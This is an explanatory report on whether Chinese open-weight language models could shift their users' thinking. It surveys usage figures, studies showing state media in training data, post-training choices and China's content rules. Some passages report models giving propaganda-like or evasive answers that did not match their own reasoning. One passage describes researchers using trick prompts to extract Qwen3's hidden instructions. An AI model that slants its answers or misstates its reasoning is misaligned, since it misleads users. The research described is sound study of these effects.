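# Could Open-Weight AI Releases Change Which Language or Worldview Shapes Their Users' Thinking?

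## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and many people now use them for some of their reading, drafting and reasoning. Some commentators think that whoever supplies these models will, over time, influence how their users think. The idea has gained force since Chinese companies began to give away strong models that anyone may download, because a model made under one country's laws and customs can now be used in offices and software anywhere. Whether this would change anyone's politics or habits of reasoning is a factual question with several parts, starting with what the companies give away.

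A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm turns during training until the model can predict text well. With a closed service, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send questions and get back only the replies. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone may download, run and modify. One example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

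An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places releases on a scale from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights published with the training data and code. Most models that journalists call open source are published without the training data and code. Outsiders can therefore study how such a model behaves but usually cannot see what it learned from, which makes arguments about where its values came from hard to settle by inspection.

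Release is also irreversible because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation or make anyone install a corrected version. In practice, open and closed models differ less than this suggests. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware, so most people will use it through a company that runs it for them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that many users of Chinese open-weight models reach them through the developers' own apps and interfaces.

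### How a model comes to answer as it does

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict very large amounts of text and picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it answers, what it refuses and how it presents itself, commonly by rewarding the kinds of answer that people rate highly and penalising the kinds they rate poorly. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to adapt it to legal drafting or to a minority language. It is often done by someone other than the model's maker, and the result is called a derivative model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

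Different people influence each stage of a model's training. Millions wrote the pre-training text, while a company and its raters decide on the post-training under some government's rules. A bank in another country, for example, may do the fine-tuning. Any of them could introduce a slant, meaning a consistent tilt of the model's answers towards one position or set of values.

The important habit on the user's side is offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as recalling, drafting or weighing reasons, to an external tool. Unlike a calculator, which only takes over arithmetic, a language model can take over work in which users form opinions. A worldview is a set of values and background assumptions that stays fairly stable across many questions. A frame is the way someone puts a particular question, and it determines what counts as the problem and what counts as a reason. For example,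 "How do we stop illegal downloads?" and "How do we get more people reading?" may be about the same website but frame the problem differently.

### One memo, and what might shift

Suppose a user at a software firm asks a model to draft a memo on whether the firm may train its own model on a competitor's outputs. This is distillation again, now as a business decision. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* describes how the American start-up Thinking Machines used text generated by an earlier Kimi model in the post-training of its own model, Inkling, and calls this a legal path. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, not a neutral judge of the law, but the case shows that firms ordinarily face this question. Reasonable people disagree about it, and it has nothing to do with Taiwan or the Communist Party.

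The choice of model could affect this user's thinking in more than one way. One is through the natural language the model reasons in. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a model might write them in Chinese or English even when the user reads only Portuguese. According to the thesis of linguistic relativity, the language people use influences how they think, so a change of language might also change the thought.

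The memo will also make a recommendation, which may shape the user's opinion on whether training on a rival's outputs is acceptable.

The frame is less visible. A memo might frame the matter as a question of contract, about what the firm agreed to when it accepted the competitor's terms of service. It might frame it as a question of property, about who owns the outputs. Or it might start from the public interest in cheap and widely available technology, in which case the competitor's restrictions need a defence. Each frame makes some facts relevant and drops others, and the user may never notice that there was a choice.

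Language, opinion and frame can change independently. Two memos might both advise against the plan, one because the firm signed a contract and the other because copying cheats the people who did the original work. Their readers would hold the same opinion of the plan but might disagree when later asked about training on novels. A user can also reject a memo's advice and still argue in its terms. So a survey of opinions could find no change while frames were shifting, and a model's habit of reasoning in Chinese would not by itself show that its conclusions differ.

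### The five links

For open-weight releases to change how their users think, five things have to hold together:

1. People use the released models, either directly or inside products that other companies build on them.
2. The models differ in slant from the ones people would otherwise use.
3. The slant shows in ordinary tasks such as memos, summaries and lesson plans, as well as in answers to political questions.
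4. Users take over some of the slant, as opinion or as frame.
5. The effects on individuals persist, and they add up across many people instead of cancelling out.

The argument fails if any link in it fails. A model might repeat an official line on Taiwan if asked, but the employees using it might only ask about invoices. A reader might notice a slanted paragraph in a memo and delete it, or accept it and forget it by the following week. Someone who uses both an American model and a Chinese one might be nudged slightly in opposite directions.

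Links that hold only weakly matter too, because the fractions multiply. As an invented example, if 30% of a country's office workers use a slanted model, a tenth of those users meet the slant in their work, a fifth of that group change their minds, and half of the changes last a year, then the model has moved 0.3% of the workforce. This estimate is crude and could easily be too low, because people use these tools every day for years, talk to colleagues and publish text that others read, so small effects might compound. Still, because the fractions multiply, a very large figure for one link, such as the number of downloads, is weak evidence of the size of the final effect.

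The evidence comes in separate pieces for the same reason. Download counts help show whether people use a model, questionnaires given to models help show whether they have a slant, and persuasion experiments help show whether users adopt it. Evidence that a model is biased is therefore not enough to show that it has changed anyone's mind.

### Cowen, Ng and Lee

One of the boldest forecasts came from the economist Tyler Cowen in an April 2025 column for The Free Press, which he excerpted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* Cowen holds that all the leading models, DeepSeek included, "think like Westerners" because they learned mostly from Western text and came mostly from San Francisco Bay Area companies with American corporate habits. DeepSeek is the main Chinese exception, but Cowen thought it highly likely that the company had distilled its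 model from OpenAI's, which is the practice the memo is about.

The inheritance Cowen has in mind goes deeper than policy opinions and includes ideas about what wins an argument and what makes a question hard. A model will speak as a Buddhist on request, but Cowen regards even this as Western, because it treats religion as an item on a menu. He expects the effect to run one way on everything except issues tied directly to Chinese politics. In his view, the Chinese service sector, and in time the Communist Party, may come to depend on Western ways of thinking, with everyone's mental frameworks "nudged in Western and American directions". A month earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *We are lucky good LLMs were invented at the time they were* (2025), he had described the major models as cosmopolitan and broadly socially liberal, and traced part of their values to a San Francisco subculture that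 dates from the 1960s or earlier.

The first half of this argument, that the models are alike, has some support. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two values surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and found all of them closer to American than to Chinese respondents. The second half, about users, is a forecast, and the published excerpt contains no data for it. Cowen was also writing about the models of spring 2025, and a suspicion about how one company trained one generation of models does not carry over to Kimi K3. The Buddhist example weakens the argument further, because if a model that speaks as a Buddhist on request still counts as Western, it is hard to say what output would not.

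Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, expects countries to gain influence as their AI models spread. Gardels, in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, reports remarks that Ng made to a gathering of Hollywood filmmakers in 2026. Ng compared models to films as a source of soft power, a country's ability to get its way by attraction instead of force or payment. He said that a model's answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 will reflect the values of the country that made it. Countries that want an open alternative to American services are adopting Chinese models, so those values spread too. Ng added that the US government had made matters worse by temporarily cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, because other governments then saw the appeal of a model that nobody can withdraw.

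Policy analysts agree on much of this. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) describe open models as a critical part of how the United States and China wield soft power. Meinhardt and colleagues include "normative influence" among the things AI leadership now depends on.

Cowen and Ng rely on the same mechanism, though their conclusions look opposite. Both think that a model takes on values from its origins, that its users absorb some of them, and that wide use turns this into influence on the scale of nations. They disagree about which way the influence runs because Cowen traces a model's values to a body of text and a style of work that nearly all models share, while Ng traces them to the maker's country.

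Ng's Tiananmen example cannot decide between the two accounts, because Cowen sets aside topics of that kind and both accounts would predict an evasive or official answer from a Chinese model. Even that prediction is less certain than it sounds, since *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models readily criticise their government. The memo is a better test. It would support Cowen's account if Chinese and American models put the question of training on a rival's outputs in the same terms, and Ng's if their framing differed in a way that followed national policy or values.

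They also make different comparisons. Ng compares a user of a Chinese model with a user of an American one, so his claim holds only if the two models differ. Cowen compares a user of any leading model with the same person relying on local newspapers, teachers and colleagues, so the models only have to differ from their users. On Cowen's account, a firm in Nairobi that drops an American service for DeepSeek changes little besides its supplier. Free Chinese weights would still matter, but in a way few in Beijing can have intended, because they would bring Western habits of thought to people who could not afford the closed services.

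Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, takes a third view, which Gardels recounts from an earlier conversation. Asked whether Chinese censorship would distort Chinese models, Lee replied that models everywhere will reflect local values and that different cultural zones "will censor different things". China forbids criticism of the Party. Lee sees culturally driven censorship of speech about race and gender in the West, and expects the Islamic world to bar blasphemy against the Prophet.

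Lee is talking about what a society stops a model from saying, which is largely determined in post-training, whereas Cowen's argument rests mainly on what models absorb in pre-training. Both could be right, since models could share a mostly Western base and have different prohibitions added in each region. Open weights make this easier, because a country that adopts a Chinese model can replace Beijing's prohibitions with its own. Meinhardt and colleagues report that several investigations found the censorship fairly easy to remove, but they add that the prospect of censorship does not deter many adopters, some of whom may never remove it. If adopters do make these changes, Chinese releases would spread many local slants rather than a single Chinese one. Lee's remark does not bear on the memo, however, because a list of banned topics does not show how a model will frame a dispute about contracts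 and copying.

Open-weight releases could also give a country influence that doesn't depend on values. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the releases to Huawei's sale of cheap telecommunications equipment to developing countries, and argues that the power comes from being the supplier everyone must return to for the next version and for the chips and cloud services that surround it. Ng makes a similar point about software supply chains. This kind of influence requires people to use the models but doesn't require any of the other four links, so China could gain a good deal of leverage from its releases without changing how any user thinks.

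## Whose open-weight models do people use?

Developers who build on open-weight models now mostly choose Chinese ones, while the general public still mostly visits American chatbots. Published figures for the Chinese share range from 6% to more than 70% because they measure different things.

Most usage figures come from one of two platforms. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models, and OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download logs, and Hugging Face (2026) published its own tally in March. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models across both platforms. The newest OpenRouter count is in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week*, published by Yicai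 Global, a Chinese state-owned outlet. For chatbots, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, used estimates of website traffic in 135 countries.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models of every kind, at most one per user per day | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
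| Hugging Face | Downloads on its site | Year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | New derivative models | February 2026 | 70% | about 26% |
| Lambert and Brand | Text processed by the ten most used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | not stated |
| Yicai Global | Text processed by all models on OpenRouter | Week to 22 November 2026 | at least 53% | at least 9% |
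| Wang and Siler-Evans | Visits to 20 chatbot websites | August 2025 | 6% | 93% |

The American share and the exact months in Hugging Face's row come from daily.dev's summary, *China is winning the open source AI race*. The download shares for Lambert and Brand are calculated from their totals of 1.15 billion Chinese, 723 million American and 163 million European downloads.

### Why the download shares disagree

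Much of the increase in the Chinese share from 17% to 41% comes from a difference in how downloads are counted. The lower count assigns each download to whoever uploaded the file. If a volunteer compresses a model from Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and uploads the smaller version, its downloads count for the volunteer. Under this method, unaffiliated users received 33.8% of downloads and international online groups another 23.8%, which left less than half for all countries combined. One group that repackages models for LM Studio, a desktop program, had 16.4%.

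The disagreement nearly disappears when the comparison covers only China and the United States. Chinese models have 52% of the two countries' combined downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, 53% in Hugging Face's, and 61% in Lambert and Brand's. China leads in all three, but by much less than the headlines suggest.

*China wins the open model race and the price to pay goes beyond economics*, an article in The Decoder, gives China an even higher share of downloads, 44.2% against 27.9% for the United States. It attributes these figures to the same study by Longpre and colleagues that reported 17.1% for China. But the article's table shows 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models alone, while the study counted 2.2 billion for all models over five years. The table probably comes from the study's public dashboard, which uses cruder data than the paper and does not remove repeat downloads. It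 may also credit repackaged models to their original makers, since unaffiliated users account for only 13.9% of its downloads.

Researchers also differ on which models to count. Models that generate text made up only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail. Many of the others sort documents, or recognise or generate images, and could not influence how someone frames a memo on copying a competitor. Lambert and Brand therefore left them out, along with everything released before ChatGPT. Interconnects, the newsletter behind the ATOM project, shows how such choices affect rankings, citing a US government count that put OpenAI first because of GPT-2, a 2019 model that automated software still downloads.

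Automated requests inflate newer download counts too. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, and developers' automated tests request the same small models repeatedly. But a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds only one to the total.

The largest reported download figure also calls for caution. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. Lambert and Brand had recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, and six months at that rate would total a little over 900 million. Fast growth and looser counting could together explain the gap.

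### What developers build on

Derivative models are a better sign of commitment, because making one takes some work. Lambert and Brand identified them by the tag uploaders use to name the parent model, and excluded any with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, so 69% may be unusually high, but Qwen had held at least 40% since May 2025. Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

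The number of Qwen derivatives also depends on the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes the site's August figure of 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba told Rai there were over 300,000. By any of these counts, Qwen is the most common starting point for people who adapt open models, although a derivative may not keep the original model's slant.

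### Tokens and visits

Counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, comes closer to measuring use. Chinese models' 72.7% share in January 2026 is of the ten leading open models only, so it excludes ChatGPT, Claude and every other closed service. Chinese open models averaged 13% of all OpenRouter traffic over 2025 and peaked at nearly 30%, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

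OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in a similar week a year earlier. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion of those tokens, including 65 trillion by a single DeepSeek model. Yicai Global apparently doesn't identify the countries of the models outside the top nine, which processed roughly 80 trillion tokens, so the table gives minimums. Yicai Global also sorts models by country, not by whether their weights are public.

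However, OpenRouter's customers are atypical because they are mostly developers who compare models and switch between them. Its figures also leave out firms that buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues considered the platform but decided against using it, because its selection and user base are limited and its numbers lean towards models that developers cannot easily get elsewhere.

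The pattern is very different for chatbot visits, which Wang and Siler-Evans compared across seven American services and thirteen Chinese ones. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months. By August it had dropped back to 6%, as visits to Chinese sites declined and American traffic kept growing.

Chinese services' share of visits varies widely between countries. During 2025 they had more than 20% of visits in 11 countries and more than 10% in 30. Their share rose from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen, but only from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. Poorer countries tended to adopt them more, though the correlation with income per person was weak (r = −0.25). Wang and Siler-Evans concluded that neither price, language support nor diplomacy explained the pattern well. Any effect of Chinese chatbots on opinion is more likely to be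 detectable in countries like Yemen than in the United States.

These data omit phone apps, programming interfaces and models that people run on their own machines. The last omission understates the use of Chinese models relative to American ones, since most of the leading American models are closed. The figures are more than a year old and predate the strongest Chinese releases.

### Kimi K3 and the current leaders

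The best-known of those releases is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published on 16 July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. Three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which is only slightly smaller, at 2.4 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 brought open-weight models close to the frontier, the highest capability available at the time. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use models like it. Kimi K3 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the median model downloaded in 2025, and its weights fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so few people will download it, however many use it.

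This has happened before on a smaller scale. The phone maker Xiaomi released the 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. By January it accounted for 27.2% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's leading open models, but its downloads were not proportionately high.

The current leaders depend on the measure. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash held the first two places by token use on OpenRouter for the five weeks to 22 November, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 flash. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models had ranked above the best American ones for quality since December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

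Companies that want open weights without a Chinese supplier can still choose popular American models. In May 2026, an American model had the most lifetime downloads in four of Lambert and Brand's seven size classes. One of these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had 37.8 million downloads, more than eight times as many as the most downloaded Qwen model of comparable size.

In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison relays Lambert's view that people vastly underestimate how many firms cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because of where they come from. Some of these firms would run the model on their own servers and know that it cannot send data back to China. One of their worries is the "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems", which is the effect this report examines. So some of the organisations most alert to slant already avoid these models.

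### A download is not a reader

*State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter traffic by the venture capital firm a16z, found that coding and creative work account for the most tokens. Code leaves little room for a worldview, since a function that sorts invoices will look much the same whoever trained the model. A story, however, carries assumptions about families, authority and what counts as a happy ending.

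Token counts also overstate the share of people who use the models for coding. A coding assistant may read an entire project to change one line, while a memo takes perhaps a thousand tokens. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand OpenRouter tokens went into memos of that length, that would still make 210 million memos a week. A small share of traffic could therefore matter, but neither downloads nor token totals measure how much of the work involves politics, law or values.

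Many people also use open models inside products that do not name them. According to Hugging Face, start-ups often use open models as default components, and more than 30% of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on its site. An account does not show that a company has built a product on an open model, let alone a Chinese one. But people who open a shop's help window usually do not know which model is answering, so they cannot take its origin into account, as a DeepSeek user might. The count of chatbot visits leaves out this kind of use, so 6% is a poor estimate of how many people read text from Chinese models.

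### What the two governments promote

The US and Chinese governments both want the world to build on their own country's open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop. Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge little for their best products, wide adoption helps them improve the models, and better models attract more users. China's State Council backed this approach in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff assessments. The plan presents AI as an international public good that benefits humanity.

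The White House was blunter in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It called for leading open models "founded on American values" and said that open models have geostrategic value, but left developers to decide whether to release their models. By contrast, the Chinese plan offers foreigners a shared benefit, even though China's domestic rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

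It is unclear how much official promotion affects which models people use. Wang and Siler-Evans found that China approached more countries about AI cooperation than the United States did, and did so earlier and more often. They thought this outreach might affect government contracts but doubted that embassies influence which chatbot people use. Daniels and Dohmen put more weight on licences, and want American firms to adopt permissive ones to counter the influence China hopes to gain.

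Some governments would prefer not to depend on either country. South Korea named five organisations in 2025 to build competitive domestic models, and in February 2026 three Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending list at once. Hugging Face finds that developers tend to use models from their own region, often because those models handle their language better.

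## How does a worldview get into a model?

A model's slant can come from the text its developer collects for pre-training, the answers the developer rewards in post-training, a government's content rules, or another company's model through distillation. The source matters to anyone who downloads the weights, because some of these influences are built into the weights and others are applied only on the developer's servers.

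### State media in the training text

Developers pre-train a model on whatever text they can collect, so it can pick up a slant that nobody intended. If officials wrote most of the Chinese text on the web about a party congress, a model asked about the congress in Chinese will tend to answer in the officials' words. This is more likely because state media often give their articles away, while many independent newspapers charge for access and The New York Times is suing to keep its articles out of training data.

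The most thorough test of this idea is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), which reports six studies, five of them on China.

For Study 1, the researchers assembled two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made by cleaning text from a huge archive of web pages. They counted two documents as a match if enough of their five-word sequences overlapped. Human coders checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off and judged that at least 85.6% involved copying.

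About 3.1 million of roughly 189 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but stayed near the average for documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had already spread elsewhere on the web.

Waight and colleagues point out that there are about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison slightly overstates the difference, because it counts copied passages on any website but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

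OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so for Study 2 the team looked for traces of state media in the finished models. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese text, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and counted how often they reproduced the rest almost word for word. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as they did for common phrases from the general Chinese web. Guessing probably doesn't explain this, because the state phrases had more possible endings in CulturaX than the common ones did. The models were therefore probably trained on this text, though that alone doesn't show that it affected their answers.

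### Adding scripted news to a model

In Study 3, Waight and colleagues tested the effect directly. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on Chinese documents. One copy got government-scripted news. A second got unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. A third got general web text from CulturaX, with matches to state-coordinated media removed. All three then got the same brief fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions.

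The team asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far, but some of the shifts were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained model answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

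The other two copies also became more favourable to China, though less so, which means ordinary Chinese text has some of the same effect and scripting adds to it. The change was greatest for questions in Chinese. It carried over to traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters. Answers in English also became more favourable to China, but to a smaller degree.

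This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data themselves, so it gives the best evidence of cause and effect. Its setup is also the least like commercial training. The scripted news came near the end of training, and models tend to be more sensitive to recent training text. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into trillions of words. The team repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions, but that is also a small model by current standards.

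### The same question in two languages

If Chinese training text affects answers in Chinese most, a commercial model trained on state media should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In Study 4, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. The assistants read both answers in one language, after translation, so they could not tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it was not.

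The team then used models as judges to widen the comparison. The judges rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the larger model had the higher percentage. Some models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese.

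The researchers had written those questions themselves. For Study 5 they used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from logged ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. An estimated 1.7% of all the Chinese-language conversations were about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, often a school essay or a text for work, and only 29 wanted an answer to a question. If a slant reaches users, it may do so more often in drafts than in answers to political questions.

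Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. In the freest countries, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the home language were slightly more critical.

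This last result is a correlation, and Turkmenistan and Norway differ in more than press freedom. English text about Turkmenistan may come mostly from foreign critics, for example, which would widen the gap even if nobody controlled the local press. The team partly checked this by using Spanish and Chinese as the comparison language, and the pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Studies 4 and 5 have a similar problem. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, and Study 3 found that general Chinese text moves a model in that direction. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap comes from state control.

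Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them. That seems right for their claim, which is about how favourably a model describes governments. It would be a further step to conclude that training text also determines how a model frames a memo about a competitor's outputs. The closest they come to showing this is a small study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, which suggests that public health authorities also influence what models say in the local language.

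None of this shows that Beijing set out to influence American models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have tried to do so, but predicts that they will. McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at the ratings company NewsGuard, thinks they already do. In Hendrix (2026), *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, she says that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

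### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The researchers collected the commercial models' answers between November 2023 and early 2025. The companies had largely retired those models by the time the paper came out, so the researchers repeated Studies 2, 4 and 6 on models from 2026 and published the results on a project website.

The *Model Audit* page repeats Study 4 with nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Unlike the paper, the new analysis leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8%, so the results for those two cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

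DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one in only 59% of comparisons. The gap was small because its English answers already described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase, which left little room for the Chinese ones to be more favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* can detect a slant shared by both languages because it compares different models in the same language and combines the results into one ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of about 40 to 1 that its answer would be rated more favourable than an average competitor's.

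*Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models complete more of the state media phrases than the older ones did. Some of that increase may come from the method, because the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and the scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the output, so longer answers have more chances to match. The comparison with ordinary web phrases is more reliable, because those had the same token limit and scoring, and models still completed the state media phrases more often.

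*Cross-National Audit* also finds the link with press freedom. Refusals are a bigger problem in this audit, since DeepSeek V4 Pro declined 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 declined 2.5%.

### What the developer rewards

Post-training follows guidelines that the company writes for the people who rate the model's answers, or for models that do the rating instead. If the guidelines favour answers that set out both sides, the model will learn to write them, even on questions that people in some countries regard as settled. Raters may pass on a worldview without any political aim, as when someone marks down a memo for ignoring the contract and so teaches the model to put contracts first.

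One result from Waight and colleagues suggests that these later choices matter a great deal. In one version of Study 3, translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese weakened the effect of the scripted news, even though the examples were general instructions.

In the other result, GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-R1's answers as more favourable to China than its own for 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. If the slant came only from Chinese web text, which both companies can collect, DeepSeek's English answers should be much more like GPT-4o's. Most of the difference probably comes from how DeepSeek chose its data, trained its model or controlled the output. The comparison can't show which, because DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data.

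ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* gives a more direct hint about Qwen. Researchers at the China Media Project used trick prompts to get Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when asked about China's international reputation. The list included instructions to focus on achievements and to "avoid any negative or critical statements". A model's account of its own instructions may be partly invented, but this one is consistent with the answers the researchers got.

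American companies make such choices too. Anthropic says it tries to make Claude politically even-handed and reports a score of 94% on its own test. Yet both of the newer Claude models in *Model Audit* still showed the language gap, with answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese. Post-training may not easily remove everything a model learned in pre-training. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove a particular influence without making the model worse.

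### Core socialist values, in the weights and in the app

Chinese developers also have to follow content rules. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve values officially listed by the Communist Party, including patriotism, harmony, democracy, freedom and equality. The list is too general to guide an engineer, but the prohibitions that follow it are more specific. They cover inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, undermining national unity and "harming the nation's image".

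The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only published weights for foreigners would apparently fall outside them. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all have users in China, and training a separate model for export would be expensive, so foreigners probably download much the same weights that the companies use for their domestic services.

Under the Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop or remove the output, which a filter can do, and correct the model through further training. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

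A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set out the safety requirements in more detail since November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that summarises its thresholds, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse 95% of 300 questions that it ought to refuse. A service could pass the refusal test by putting a filter in front of the model, in which case the downloaded weights might still answer those questions.

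Other requirements apply to the training text itself. An earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, covers both pre-training and later training data, and a sample passes only if it contains none of 31 listed risks. A draft standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists violations of core socialist values first among the risks in such data. If developers follow these rules closely, the effects on foreign users last longer than those of a filter, because switching off a filter takes no skill, while a model trained without critical accounts of an event can't give them until someone trains it on them. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

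ChinaFile reports that early users of DeepSeek's app saw R1 write out its reasoning on a sensitive question, then abruptly delete it and say that it could not answer. This kind of censorship applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app and website, so people who run the weights on their own computers avoid most of it.

People who download R1 do not avoid all of its censorship. Three researchers at the University of Southern California asked the model more than 600 sensitive questions, and it gave no answer to fewer than 2% of them. Far more often, it gave a full reply that read like propaganda or missed the question. Over 11% of its answers did not match its own reasoning or what the researchers had asked. Because a filter can delete an answer but does not write one, the slanted wording probably comes from the weights and remains after download. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago also argues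 that censorship distorts the training data as a whole, causing errors on subjects unrelated to politics. This would matter for the memo, but she offers no measurements.

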